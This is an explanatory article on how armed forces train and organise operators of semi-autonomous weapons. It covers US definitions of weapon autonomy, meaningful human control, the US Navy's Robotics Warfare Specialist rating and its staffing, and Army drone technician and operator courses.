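# Trained operators of semi-autonomous military systems: human-machine teaming, accountability and meaningful human control

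## What an operator of a semi-autonomous system does

In military robotics, an operator is the person who launches, directs, monitors or stops a machine in use, as distinct from the commander who orders its use and the developer who builds it. Operators work with uncrewed systems, which are vehicles with nobody aboard, steered either by a person at a distance or by software for most of the trip. Operators have existed for decades, but armed forces are now making the work a separate occupation. The US Navy created the Robotics Warfare Specialist in February 2024 as a rating, an enlisted occupation with its own training, badge and promotion path. The Pentagon wants more jobs like this. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on a memo that set 4 December 2026 as the date for directing the services on robotics career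 fields and ratings.

An operator's work on watch depends on how much the machine does alone. A set of American definitions is the usual way to describe this for armed machines.

### Four kinds of weapon

Ashton Carter, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, issued the first US policy on autonomy in weapons in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Analysts now cite the 2023 version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023), Scharre, who led the group that drafted the original, called the 2023 version the first major update since 2012. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) required the department to revise the directive within 90 days of 5 June, but no new text appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 definitions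 are still the ones to learn.

The Department of Defense classifies weapons mainly by who or what picks the target. It does not assign these categories to named weapons, so the examples that follow are matched to them by publicly known behaviour.

The simplest case is a remotely operated platform, which an operator actively controls without being on board. For example, a pilot and a sensor operator fly the MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed drone, from a ground station. They look for the target through its cameras and release the weapon themselves.

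A semi-autonomous weapon system is one intended, once activated, to engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. One example is the AIM-120 AMRAAM, an American air-to-air missile. A pilot picks an aircraft and fires, and the missile's own radar follows the target over the last stretch. Software in such a system may find candidate targets, point them out, rank the selected ones, time the shot and steer the final approach, so long as the operator chooses the target. A specific target group is a particular group, such as one formation of tanks or one flotilla, so an operator who sends a weapon to attack any tank of a certain model has not selected a target in this sense.

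Under the definition, whether a missile counts as semi-autonomous can depend partly on the people who fire it. Some homing missiles lock on only after launch, but they still count as semi-autonomous if crews follow tactics and procedures that maximize the likelihood that only the selected target is within the seeker's view. A careless crew could use the same missile as something close to an autonomous weapon.

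An autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The department includes operator-supervised autonomous weapon systems in this class, although these let an operator end an engagement before damage reaches unacceptable levels. A standard example is Phalanx, a radar-directed gun that many warships carry against incoming missiles. In automatic mode it detects, tracks and fires without a further command, but a sailor can halt it.

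The Israeli Harpy has no such supervisor. It is a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area and then dives onto its target. It homes in on radar signals within an area its crew has chosen, but no one chooses which radar it strikes. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the person operating an autonomous weapon may not know precisely which target it will strike, or when and where.

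It is not always clear whether a weapon is semi-autonomous or autonomous. Many drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine carry software that takes control for the last 500 metres of the approach, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026). Such a drone is semi-autonomous if the pilot marks one particular vehicle before handing over control, and autonomous if the software can choose among several vehicles after the handover. Both attacks would look the same to an observer on the ground, and public information often does not establish how far a human took part in a given attack.

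A second difficulty is that an operator may "select" a target from a list that other software has compiled. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for treating that targeting software as a weapon system in its own right, since it fuses the sensor feeds and picks what to strike. The 2023 definitions allow software to suggest targets to an operator without changing the weapon's class, and they set no minimum for how much thought the operator must give a suggestion before accepting it. The 2023 text also changes the 2012 term "human operator" to "operator", as Human Rights Watch (2023) noted, but its glossary specifies that an operator is a person.

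A weapon labeled purely semi-autonomous is exempt from the senior Pentagon review that most autonomous weapons must pass before development and again before fielding. An operator-supervised weapon that defends uncrewed vessels by targeting equipment rather than people is also exempt.

### In the loop, on the loop, and in a team

Officers and journalists more often say that a human is "in the loop" or "on the loop." With a human in the loop, the machine waits for a person to approve an action, while with a human on the loop, it acts unless a person stops it. A machine of the second kind therefore carries on if its operator looks away for ten seconds.

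Neither phrase appears in the 2023 directive, and they match its definitions only loosely. The AMRAAM pilot is in the loop when choosing a target aircraft but out of it once the missile's own radar has taken over. A human described as "in the loop" therefore may or may not be able to change anything after firing.

The distinction matters in current American planning. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026 carried by NDTV, described an April revision of US targeting doctrine. The revision describes current practice as human-in-the-loop, with a human initiating actions, and anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". That would change the operator's job from making decisions to catching bad ones.

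Engineers have an older term for much of this work, supervisory control, which means setting goals for an automated system, monitoring it and intervening when needed, instead of steering it by hand. A sailor who gives a boat a patrol route and then watches a display is doing this, and so is the Phalanx operator. The term also covers work with unarmed machines, so research on cockpits and control rooms is relevant to weapons.

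In human-machine teaming, people and machines each carry out part of a task and adjust to one another. A boat might hold its course and avoid collisions while the sailor works out which radar contacts deserve a closer look, and the sailor might take back the steering in a crowded channel. The word "team" suggests too much, because a machine can do part of the work but cannot be held responsible for the outcome. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, records that the UN expert group on these weapons has rejected language that treats them as human-like.

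### Three ways of controlling a weapon

In 2020, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the International Committee of the Red Cross set out three ways to control a weapon. Having an operator watch a screen, ready to stop the weapon, is only one of them. Puscas reports that this scheme has since become common in the UN talks.

The first kind of control limits the weapon itself. Its makers or users can restrict the types of target it may attack, how long it may stay active and what tasks it may perform. For example, they can limit a munition to attacking radar emitters and have it shut down after an hour. The second kind limits where people use the weapon, for example by confining it to a stretch of sea with no civilian traffic. The third is intervention during use, in which a person supervises the weapon and can redirect or stop it.

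The operator needs a working link to the machine only to intervene. The operator sets the limits on target, time and place before launch, and they still apply if the link is lost. This is why the UN expert group could accept that effective human control need not mean direct, manual control. An operator who has set tight limits on a weapon may have more control over it than one who watches a loosely limited weapon on a video feed.

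The limits can also fail. A restriction to warships works only if the sensors can tell a warship from a trawler, and a boundary at sea works only if the vessel's position fix is correct. Conditions also change after launch. Puscas describes intervention as a way to cover cases where the other forms of control falter or events depart from the plan. Intervention is therefore the fallback for the other two methods, but it is the only one of the three that jamming can remove.

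### A mission from planning to review

The operator's part is easiest to see over a whole mission, say a patrol by an armed uncrewed boat.

The developer and the commander have already made many decisions when the operator begins planning. The developer has decided what the sensors can distinguish, what the operator's display shows and whether the boat stops, returns home or continues its task if it loses its link to the operator. The commander decides whether to use the boat, and sets the area, the hours and the rules for using force. Under the Department of Defense directive, senior commanders must keep that use consistent with the system's design, testing and operator training. The operator turns the order into routes and settings, and is well placed to notice if the order requires something the boat cannot do.

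The commander authorises the launch, and the operator activates the system after checking its sensors, weapons and communications. After that, the operator has almost no influence over a fire-and-forget missile, but begins a watch over a boat on a long patrol.

The operator spends most of that watch monitoring, which means comparing the boat's reports with what was expected under the plan and deciding when a difference matters. The operator does all of this through the interface, which consists of screens and controls. The directive therefore requires an interface that trained operators can readily understand, with clear feedback on system status and a clear division between the operator's actions and the system's. Even when an interface meets these requirements, the operator can judge only the information its developer chose to display.

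An operator can intervene by approving or refusing a target, changing the route or switching the weapon off. The commander may have reserved some of these decisions for a higher level, in which case the operator has to ask, which takes time. The developer must design the weapon to complete its engagements within the time, area and other limits that the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing.

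During recovery, the operator brings the boat back and makes its weapons safe. If the boat has stopped communicating or broken down, the commander decides whether to abandon it or send people to retrieve it.

Review comes last, and it is the stage at which people can be held accountable for how they controlled the system. Investigators need to learn what the sensors registered, what the operator saw and who approved what. They ask whether there was an "unintended engagement", meaning force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target, including unacceptable harm to bystanders. The department lists human error as a possible cause of failure alongside jamming, coding errors, poor human-machine interaction and situations nobody anticipated, so investigators may find a cause other than operator error. If the developer then changes the software, it must be tested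 again.

### Two claims about the trained operator

Governments tend to answer critics of lethal machines by pointing to the people involved in using them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg, in a report carried by NDTV, that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The department's directive requires the services to certify that operators have had suitable training, and requires personnel to remain responsible for how they use AI.

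This answer combines two claims, that a trained operator keeps human control meaningful and that the operator gives the law someone to hold responsible. Either can be true without the other. An operator with four seconds to react may be formally responsible without having had any real control, and a crew may control a weapon well but leave no record of which member approved a strike.

Meaningful human control is a disputed standard. The British campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase, which has shaped the debate ever since. The standard requires that humans have enough understanding, time and power over a weapon's use of force to direct it and to answer for it, but nobody has settled how much is enough. Philosophers have proposed stricter conditions, and Puscas observes that theoretical, practical and legal ambiguities remain, including which legal rules would follow from the principle.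 A treaty will not resolve them soon. Mother Jones reported that at a conference in Geneva in November 2026, states gave themselves two more years to work on proposals that may turn out to be optional.

The United States instead requires, under a Department of Defense directive, that weapons be designed so that both commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The directive's glossary does not define "appropriate", so the level can vary with the weapon and the setting. "Judgment" is also more permissive than "control", because a commander can exercise judgment by choosing the area and time before launch and then have no further contact with the weapon, while control suggests continuing influence over it. A weapon like Harpy might therefore meet the American standard but not a strict reading of "meaningful human control".

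### A hypothetical case: six boats

Suppose a sailor at a console on shore supervises six armed uncrewed boats on patrol. The link to one of them drops. The sailor cannot tell whether the cause is jamming or a fault, and the other five boats still need watching. Some minutes later, the disconnected boat's software classifies a fishing vessel as hostile.

If the boat's weapon is semi-autonomous, it should hold its fire, because no operator has selected the fishing vessel. The wrong label could still cause harm if the link returns and a busy sailor accepts it. If the weapon is an operator-supervised autonomous one, the boat can fire even though nobody is supervising it. The rule about ending an engagement or asking the operator may not help, because the boat cannot contact the operator without a link, and nothing triggers the rule if the software has mistaken the fishing vessel for a proper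 target inside the permitted area and hours. A limit on target type also fails, because the software has misclassified the vessel. Before the sailor's watch begins, the commander could still protect the crew by limiting the patrol to areas away from fishing grounds, and the developer could do so by making the weapon lock whenever the link drops.

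## Official records: the US Navy's robotics warfare jobs

In the US Navy, the sailor supervising those six boats would probably be a Robotics Warfare Specialist, or RW. The Navy has published the order that created the job, a list of its tasks, regular staffing counts and news stories by its own public affairs staff. Personnel offices write such records to recruit, assign and promote people, so the records contain a lot of detail about what the Navy wants from these sailors but very little about how well they perform.

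### The order of February 2024

Vice Admiral Richard Cheeseman, the Navy's personnel chief, released the order creating the Robotics Warfare Specialist (RW) rating on 22 February 2024. The U.S. Navy's *Establishment of the Robotics Warfare Specialist Rating* (2024) has RW sailors operate and maintain robotic systems "at the tactical edge", meaning with the fighting units. It also makes them the Navy's specialists in the software on board, including computer vision, which interprets images, and the programs that steer a vehicle and carry out its mission. This knowledge bears directly on control because a sailor who understands why image recognition might mistake a trawler for a warship has a better chance of catching the mistake.

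Until then, sailors had worked with drones outside their primary jobs, which hurt their chances of promotion, according to Military.com's *New Navy Robotics Job Aimed at Getting Specialized Sailors to Work* (2024). The Navy examines enlisted sailors in their own rating, so an electrician who had spent a tour flying drones still had to compete with other electricians on electrical questions. After the tour, the sailor might go back to electrical work, and the Navy would lose that experience. RW sailors take RW exams and can work with uncrewed systems for their whole career. Cheeseman wrote that he wanted them to do this work "as their primary duty".

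Mullinax (2024) reported in *Navy Pins First Robotics Warfare Specialist* that Admiral Lisa Franchetti, who led the Navy at the time, also wanted sailors with enough practice on sensors and autonomy programs to "provide input in machine-learning feedback processes". To do this, operators would have to notice when the software goes wrong and tell developers where.

The Navy filled the robotics warfare (RW) rating with existing sailors. Active-duty sailors from E-4 to E-9, which covers petty officers and chiefs, could apply to convert. The order gave preference to those who had served in uncrewed-vehicle units or held a relevant skill code, and it described RW as initially "a small and highly selective rating". Commanders could recommend against a move but could not block an otherwise qualified candidate on their own, because a senior official in the personnel bureau made the decision.

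The current rules are stricter than the order, which opened conversion to every rating. According to the U.S. Navy page for the RW community, as of August 2026, applicants need one of seven skill codes, a security clearance, US citizenship and a combined score of 222 on four parts of the military entrance exam (for example, arithmetic, mathematics, electronics and general science). These are sensible requirements for a technician, but none of them measures how long a person can stay alert while monitoring a screen when little is happening.

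Halldale's *Insights on US Navy's New Robotics Warfare Specialist Rating*, a trade article from spring 2024, describes the seven codes. Three are for underwater vehicles, two are for the mixed air, surface and ground vehicles of expeditionary units, one is for aerial drones in special operations and one is for aerial drone maintenance. Two of the seven cover only maintenance, so a sailor could be eligible to convert to the rating without having run a mission. None of the descriptions mentions firing a weapon, though the special operations code covers all "mission payloads", a term broad enough to include weapons.

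Master Chief Christopher Rambert, a former aviation electrician's mate, became the first RW on 27 February 2024, after more than three years of staff work on the new career field. He told Mullinax that candidates had to want to join something that "might not be entirely defined by policy". Any new occupation may have gaps in its policy, but they are more worrying when the work involves weapons, because operators rely on policy to know when to stop.

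### From boot camp to the console

A recruit who signs up as an RW completes ten weeks of boot camp, then attends an "A" school, which teaches the basics of a rating. RW had no "A" school of its own when it began, so recruits attend the one for electronics technicians, according to the U.S. Navy's *Establishment of Robotics Warfare Specialist Rating Fact Sheet* (2024). They then attend a "C" school, which teaches a particular machine, before joining a unit and qualifying on its equipment.

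The U.S. Navy's *NEOCS Package for the Establishment of the Robotics Warfare Specialist Rating*, the staff paper behind the order, lists the length of the future RW "A" school as "TBD" and places all initial training in roughly the first year of service. The Navy expected to be ready to launch the school by fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. There is no public record of whether the school has opened or how long the "C" schools last.

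Some sailors have entered robotics warfare by a shorter route. The U.S. Navy's *Pioneers of the Future* (2025) follows sailors who had enlisted without a rating and then moved into the field. They spent six weeks at Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Academy learning to assemble, operate and maintain robots and to plan missions with them. Six weeks is a short time for that much material, and these sailors presumably learn much of what they need to know about a given machine at their first unit.

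Navy instructors do most of the teaching. Lieutenant Meagan Morrison, a Navy spokeswoman, told Halldale that contractors or industry partners teach only the relatively new platforms, and that online lessons generally come before practical work. Using outside teachers for new platforms is reasonable because nobody in the Navy yet knows those platforms as well as their makers do, but sailors may first hear about the weaknesses of the newest systems from the companies that sell them.

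During a 48-month first sea tour, an RW must earn at least one warfare qualification and every apprentice and journeyman qualification in their community. In an aviation squadron, for example, the sailor should qualify as a plane captain, who looks after an aircraft on the ground, and as an inspector of other people's repairs. A sailor who works with mine-hunting robots qualifies on different equipment under different supervisors. Sailors with the same badge can therefore have quite different skills, and the badge alone does not show that a sailor can supervise an armed boat.

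Under the staff paper's career plan, an RW makes E-4 after about 1.8 years on average, E-5 after four, E-6 after eight and chief (E-7) after fourteen. Tours at sea alternate with three-year tours ashore. To make chief, a sailor should have led a work centre or division for a year, earned a warfare pin and done well in readiness inspections. Instructor duty also counts. The criteria reward leadership but include no separate measure of how well a candidate supervises a machine. The plan's list of typical sea assignments includes helicopter squadrons, uncrewed patrol squadrons, bomb disposal units and special operations teams, but not drone-boat squadrons, which now provide the most visible RW work.

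### How many there are

Morrison told Military.com in 2024 that the Navy expected about 400 sailors to fill the rating at first. The latest edition of the U.S. Navy's one-page staffing sheet, *Robotics Warfare Specialist* (2026), lists 461 as of 17 July 2026. The December 2025 and March 2026 editions show the trend.

| | 5 December 2025 | 20 March 2026 | 17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RW sailors | 396 | 428 | 461 |
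| Planned posts, fiscal year 2026 | 514 | 452 | 452 |
| Sailors as a share of planned posts | 77% | 95% | 102% |
| Sailors at E-3 and below | 28 | 36 | 54 |
| Sailors at E-4 | 11 | 16 | 16 |
| Sailors at E-5 | 96 | 117 | 134 |

The rating rose from 77% to 102% full in seven months because the Navy gained 65 sailors and cut the number of planned posts by 62. With December's number of planned posts, it would have been about 90% full in July. The Navy still plans to grow the rating, to 502 posts in fiscal year 2027.

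The rating is short of junior petty officers, with 16 sailors at E-4 for 48 planned posts, while one in four RW sailors is a chief of some grade. This is expected in an occupation that began by converting experienced people, and it has the advantage, as Morrison pointed out, that these sailors already had much of the advanced training they needed. But the Navy first expects an RW to pilot and monitor a vehicle at E-4, so the shortage is in the ranks that would ordinarily supply many of the operators.

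Recruits are starting to enter the rating. Sailors below E-4 cannot convert to it, so the 54 in the lowest grades must have joined as recruits or as sailors without a rating. Only one of them held a place in a unit at sea or ashore in July, which suggests that nearly all the others were still in training. Morrison had said that boot camp entrants would begin as early as late 2024, and a U.S. Navy recruiting story introduced the first woman to sign a contract for the rating. The public record does not show when the first of these recruits finished training.

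The Navy has also put sea duty first. In July it had 274 RW sailors for 245 authorised posts at sea, but only 120 for the 166 posts ashore. The shore jobs include teaching at the schools and working in test squadrons. If the vacancies ashore stay unfilled, the Navy will have fewer experienced people to train the recruits now arriving.

Staffing figures are good evidence of the Navy's intent and investment. It has paid for permanent posts, moved experienced people into them and begun bringing in new recruits, which it would not do for a short experiment. But the figures show only that the people in these posts have the right formal qualifications, not whether they would question a wrong label on a screen when tired or think clearly in combat.

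### The drone-boat squadrons

The clearest examples of the work at sea are two Unmanned Surface Vessel Squadrons in California, USVRON 1 and USVRON 3. USVRON 1 leads the introduction of medium uncrewed vessels, which are the size of a small ship, and their sensors, networks and payloads. USVRON 3 works with the Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC), which is the size of a speedboat. Seapower Magazine's *U.S. Navy Establishes Robotic and Autonomous Systems Warfighting Development Center* (2026) includes a photograph of a GARC operating in a Norwegian bay under a Navy task force in May 2026. The technology is still young, and Navy drone boats had accidents during tests in 2025.

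The same sailors run and repair these boats. Chief Christian Butler of USVRON 3 told Sanders (2025, *Where Robots Dare*) that as an electronics technician he had mostly fixed equipment for others to use, but an RW is expected "to operate the system you just fixed". Combining the jobs could help with control, because someone who has replaced a boat's navigation sensor knows how it fails and may be quicker to suspect it when the boat's reported position looks odd. But repairs also take time away from practising on watch.

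The public record has no watch list for either squadron, so it does not show how many people supervise how many boats. The U.S. Navy's *Robotics Warfare Specialist (RW)* (2026), a set of job standards updated in April, lists duties by rank for the whole rating. An E-4 pilots the vehicle, monitors it and its control station, works its sensors, reports contacts and changes its mission settings. An E-5 develops and briefs the mission plan and supervises its execution. An E-6 checks the plan and manages the operation. An E-7 approves the plan, assigns the crew and coordinates with whoever controls the surrounding air or water.

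The standards use "pilot" both for steering by hand and for supervising software that may steer for much of a trip. They also have sailors practise on simulators and hand over a mission in progress to the next watch. Handovers are risky for supervision because the incoming operator has only a few minutes to learn what the boat has been doing and which of its reports the last operator had begun to doubt.

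The official records contain much less about weapons. The community page lists precision strike and anti-surface warfare among the missions that RW sailors support. The job standards give some E-6 sailors the task of employing "deliverable effects", with "kinetic" (physical force) among the examples. The Navy marks this task as non-core, meaning it is not central to every RW's work. Some E-7 sailors have the task of informing "kill-web decision makers to accelerate decision cycle". A kill web is a network that connects many sensors to many weapons. The wording implies that someone else makes the decision and the RW helps that person make it faster. The public record does not show who makes the decision on any given boat, or who may order a weapon released.

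It is also unclear which of the squadrons' boats carry weapons, if any. The Navy has armed other drone boats. A photograph in Halldale's article shows a Devil Ray, a fast craft from outside both squadrons, with a launcher for miniature missiles during an exercise in the Arabian Gulf. Butler told Sanders that uncrewed systems can find targets and that "the other thing they can provide is destruction", but he was describing what such systems can offer in future operations, not what a GARC carries today. The GARC's name and the published accounts of USVRON 3 present it as a reconnaissance craft.

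### Officers for uncrewed ships

The Navy created no matching specialty for officers, and the 2024 fact sheet ruled one out. Officers can instead take a path within the existing surface warfare community called Surface Warfare Officer – Unmanned, or SWO-U. RW sailors who want a commission have to use the same routes as everyone else.

The first two SWO U graduates finished in March 2026. DVIDS's *First SWO U Officers set to bring unmanned expertise to the Fleet* reports that Ensigns Patrick Close and Andrew Xie completed twelve months at USVRON 1. They supported operations and exercises, helped plan missions, led sailors and dealt with the companies and program offices responsible for the vessels. Each qualified as an Unmanned Surface System Specialist. They then left for the basic course for new officers and a first tour on an ordinary warship.

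SWO-U officers will alternate between crewed warships and drone-boat commands, with the prospect of commanding at sea. An officer who orders the use of an armed boat might therefore have worked closely with such boats as an ensign, which should help the officer set limits that the machine can keep to. After two or three years on a destroyer, however, an officer may return to drone boats to find that the software has changed considerably, and would have to rely on the enlisted specialists to explain it.

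The Naval Academy, which trains future officers at Annapolis, has begun to give its students some experience earlier. The War Department reported that the academy ran a course called YP NEXT in July and August 2026. Midshipmen launched air, surface and underwater drones from the academy's 100-foot patrol craft. In a simulation built with the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, they used custom-coded search patterns to map the water, track and identify targets, and simulate destroying them. The department also directed 80 small first-person-view drones to the academy so that students could get used to cheap, expendable machines for attack and reconnaissance. Company representatives and instructors from the Marine Corps and the academy taught classes on attack drones.

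The summer course was an introduction, and the academy wants to build on it by teaching robotics and autonomy in all four years of the degree. Although a summer course cannot make a midshipman a competent drone commander, it can give future officers a basic sense of what the machines do, which will help those who later have to decide whether to use one on a mission.

### A centre for tactics

On 24 September 2026 the Navy set up the Robotic and Autonomous Systems Warfighting Development Center at Little Creek, Virginia. Harper's *Navy creates warfighting development center in Virginia* (2026) reports that Admiral Daryl Caudle, Franchetti's successor as Chief of Naval Operations, wants the center to bring "operational coherence" to the Navy's work with drones. The need is plain from The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Gives Unmanned Systems Their Own Warfighting Development Center*, which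 lists a series of earlier offices and units that each dealt with some part of the problem.

The Center covers air, surface and undersea systems and reports to Fleet Forces Command. It does not take over existing drone units, so USVRON 1 and 3 keep their work. Its staff will test equipment, write tactics and pass on what they learn to the separate office that buys the machines. They will also build a framework for tactical instruction, according to ExecutiveGov's *Navy Launches Robotic, Autonomous Systems Warfighting Center*. That could eventually make training more uniform across units whose sailors now qualify on different machines in different ways. Rear Admiral Melvin Smith, the Center's first commander, called the opening "just day one", and the Center has yet to reach full capability.

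Ceder reported in Military Times that the Center will first train sailors on site to use the systems in combat and then develop a way of teaching the rest of the Navy. Its staff will test machines at sea against simulated threats and with poor communications. Machines that still do the job will move towards service, and the Navy will retire those that fail. In Caudle's account, the trained sailor is one of several parts that all have to work. He said combat power comes when "a trained sailor can employ a reliable system" with the right support, including networks, software, maintenance, tactics and authorities.

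The Center's most important plan for human control is to help write concepts with strict guidelines for how commanders build mission plans, and with frameworks that autonomous systems have to operate within. Ceder notes that these matter most when the connection between the machine and the human in the loop is compromised. Only the limits set before launch still apply then. For the six-boat patrol, guidelines could require such limits instead of leaving them to each commander.

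Guidelines like these would shift part of the responsibility from the operator to the commander and the people who write the rules. That seems fair, because they have time to think about a lost link that the operator may not have. But the guidelines are still only planned, and how much protection they give will depend on details the Navy has yet to publish.

### What the job covers and what control would need

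To keep an armed machine under control, an operator most needs to notice when it is wrong, know what it cannot do, understand the law on the use of force and have the authority to stop an attack. The April 2026 job standards show how far the Navy has written each of these into the RW job. The standards list tasks rather than course content, so sailors may well learn other things in class or in their units.

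Most of the tasks on the list are maintenance. For the specialists who do the hands-on work, it contains 79 maintenance tasks, 21 for operating vehicles and nine for operating sensors. The imbalance is somewhat smaller than these counts suggest, because the Navy lists the repair of each type of component separately, while "pilot" is a single entry that could take up an entire watch. Even so, the counts fit Butler's description of a job in which the same person is both technician and operator.

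| What control needs | Closest tasks in the job standards | What the standards do not mention |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing machine error | Compare contacts across several sensors; query identification signals; monitor the vehicle | Checking the software's own classification of a target |
| Knowing the machine's limits | Assess operating constraints and likely sensor performance; analyse how the environment affects sensors and weapons | Conditions in which recognition software tends to fail |
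| Knowing the law on force | None | The law of war; rules of engagement |
| Authority to stop an attack | Update mission settings; supervise or manage the operation | Aborting; who may do it, and when |

The Navy covers vehicles' physical limits best. An RW learns to work out how far a vehicle can go on its fuel, how deep or high it can operate and how well its sensors are likely to perform in the expected conditions. A sailor who knows that heavy seas degrade a boat's radar can advise against a mission or be more suspicious of the radar's contacts.

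The tasks on noticing error are useful but limited. Many civilian ships broadcast their identity over a system called AIS, and the Navy expects an RW at E-4 to be able to query it. In the fishing boat example, this check might show that the "hostile" contact was a registered trawler. The check fails if the crew has switched the transmitter off or an enemy is sending false signals. The sailor also has to think to check, which is hardest when five other boats need attention and the software shows high confidence in its label.

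The standards fall furthest short of the founding order on software. In 2024 the Navy promised experts in computer vision, autonomy and machine learning. In the 2026 task list for specialists, autonomy appears only as software to configure. Sailors load it, update it and record its version. This work is necessary, but none of the listed tasks requires them to judge whether the software's conclusions are right. Franchetti's idea of operators who feed errors back to developers depends on that skill. Sailors do archive and analyse log files after a mission, so they may find mistakes then. This helps with the next mission and leaves evidence for investigators.

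No task in the standards names the law of war or the rules of engagement. Sailors could learn both elsewhere, since the standards cover only what is particular to the occupation. Still, the omission suggests that the Navy does not regard legal judgement about targets as a distinctive part of the RW's work. If it did, we would expect the standards to list it with tasks such as analysing threat data and drawing exclusion zones on a chart.

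The records also don't mention the authority to stop an attack. An RW who can pilot a boat and change its mission settings can presumably turn it away from a target, but may not have permission to do so, particularly as a junior petty officer who doubts a target that a senior officer has already approved. The standards do have crews practise crew resource management, a method from aviation that trains junior members to speak up and senior ones to listen. Speaking up might be enough if there is time for a discussion. If there are only a few seconds, the sailor needs to know beforehand whether stopping the boat without asking is part of the job, and the public record does not show what the Navy tells them.

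## Official records: how other services and navies train operators

The US Navy made supervising machines a permanent occupation when it created the Robotics Warfare Specialist. Other forces have faced the same choice, and some of them also teach the skill in short courses to people who keep their existing jobs. Specialists get more training and practice, but a few hundred of them are not enough to give every unit with a drone a qualified person. Course notices, service news stories and trade reporting show what each force has chosen, but like the Navy's records, they contain little about how well people later do the job.

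### The Army's robotics technicians

In October 2026 the US Army inducted its first ten 390A robotics technicians at its special warfare school, according to Military Times. They are warrant officers, technical experts who rank between enlisted soldiers and commissioned officers. Their job is to program, build and repair robots and fit them into combat plans.

Commanders had wanted a career like this for years. In Army Times' *New MOS and formations could come to Army spec ops in tech-savvy era* (2022), Lieutenant General Jonathan Braga, who then led the Army's special operations forces, said that some of his soldiers were already building drones from scratch and teaching themselves to code, but he lacked "a proper career field and pipeline" to keep them. He also asked whether a future unit might be two people with 20 drones or one person with 100. He had no results to report, but the numbers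 give an idea of how much he thought one soldier might have to supervise.

The Army chose not to train its existing special forces soldiers to do this work. Chief Warrant Officer 5 Jerry Brown explained in a release quoted by Military Times that robotics "cannot be an additional task or an additional hat for someone on the ODA", the twelve-soldier team on which the Special Forces are built. Braga had already pointed out that the team's structure dates from 1952, and that the same twelve people now have to deal with cyber and space operations as well as everything they did before. *How the U.S. is preparing operators for tomorrow's warfare* (Camargos Pereira, 2026) reports a similar complaint from Tyler Van Hook, a contractor whose company works for special operations forces. He said that operators now fly drones and set up networks but get no more training time than before. Van Hook has a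 commercial interest in the problem, but his argument is plausible, since learning to program a drone takes time away from training in medicine, languages or shooting.

Candidates take a 19-week course in which they build drones that navigate without GPS or radio signals. The Army says these drones will rely mainly on artificial intelligence and machine learning to reach their targets. The design is meant to let drones keep flying through jamming, but without a radio link nobody can call them back, so the only human control left is the limits set before launch. A fibre-optic cable would avoid this problem by keeping the operator connected through a link that an enemy cannot jam. The Army had not told Military Times whether candidates would learn to build cable-linked drones.

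The 390A also combines the jobs of developer and operator, which normally belong to two people. According to Soldier Systems Daily's *US Army Opens Recruiting for Robotics Warrant Officer MOS*, the duties include planning robotic operations, engineering and fabricating the machines, and managing their "kinetic and sensor payloads". Like an RW sailor who repairs boats, a technician who built a drone should know its weak points. But if there were an accident, the same person would be responsible for both the design and the plan, with fewer independent checks between them. The Pentagon's requirement to retest weapon software after changes is also harder to follow if a technician is rewriting that software in the field.

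Applicants in 2025 had to be serving in a special operations unit, hold a Secret clearance and be able to complete a three-year tour after training. They did not need to have completed the Special Forces qualification course. Under the original plan, which officials described to Task & Purpose for *The Army is planning for a new robotics technician MOS*, the job was to open to soldiers of every occupation and eventually to recruits with no military experience.

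The same school also teaches a Robotics and Technology Integrators Course, whose first class graduated on 29 May 2026. *Forging Overmatch* (Wasickanin, 2026) does not describe it as the 390A course, and its graduates included a captain and a staff sergeant, but it has a similar purpose and lasts 18 weeks. Students learn sensor processing, machine learning and how radio signals behave, and they build air, ground and surface vehicles. They spend the last two weeks against a live opponent who can do anything that might defeat them. This is a better test than a scripted exercise because students must handle failures that their instructors did not plan.

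Wasickanin contrasts these integrators with the graduates of a separate operator course, who are skilled at piloting, deploying and maintaining robots. An integrator understands how the system works and can take it apart and change it. The distinction makes sense technically, but it could leave the operator without the integrator's knowledge. The 390A technicians will advise commanders at brigade and group level, so someone else may be at the controls when the drone's software picks out the wrong vehicle. The technicians' knowledge then helps only if they have already passed it on to the operator or built it into the plan.

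### Drone operators who also do repairs

Most of the Army's full-time drone operators will have a different job, 15X tactical unmanned aircraft system specialist, which replaces the separate jobs of flying drones (15W) and repairing them (15E). Nieberg (2026), in *The Army’s new drone-first soldiers are already graduating from training school*, reports that a 15X spends 15 weeks at Fort Huachuca, Arizona, learning to assemble, fix and fly small, medium and large drones. More than 250 soldiers had graduated by the end of August 2026, and Colonel Michael Gourgues, who runs the training, expected 770 by the end of the year. The Army plans to have 2,000 to 3,000 15Xs. About two-thirds of the first wave are new recruits, so this is already a much larger entry-level occupation than the Navy's RW rating.

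Gourgues said the Army had bought many kinds of drone, so his task was like having 30 weapons and making sure that soldiers could shoot them all. His instructors aim to produce a "jack of all trades" who can learn a new machine in a few hours. That may be enough time to learn the controls, but it is much less likely to be enough to learn when the software makes mistakes, since some mistakes appear only in particular weather or terrain.

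The instructors also change the course for every class. When they saw reports of cable-controlled drones in current wars, they could buy one and show it to students within a week or two. This keeps the lessons current, but as with the RW badge, two soldiers with the same job title may have learned different things.

The Army kept the 15X in its aviation branch because the larger drones share airspace with helicopters and jets. Operators need to know about weather, air traffic control and flight rules, which takes longer to teach than flying a small quadcopter. Gourgues acknowledged that other soldiers can fly small drones, but he sees the specialist's advantage as knowing how to advise a commander on the best use of a drone.

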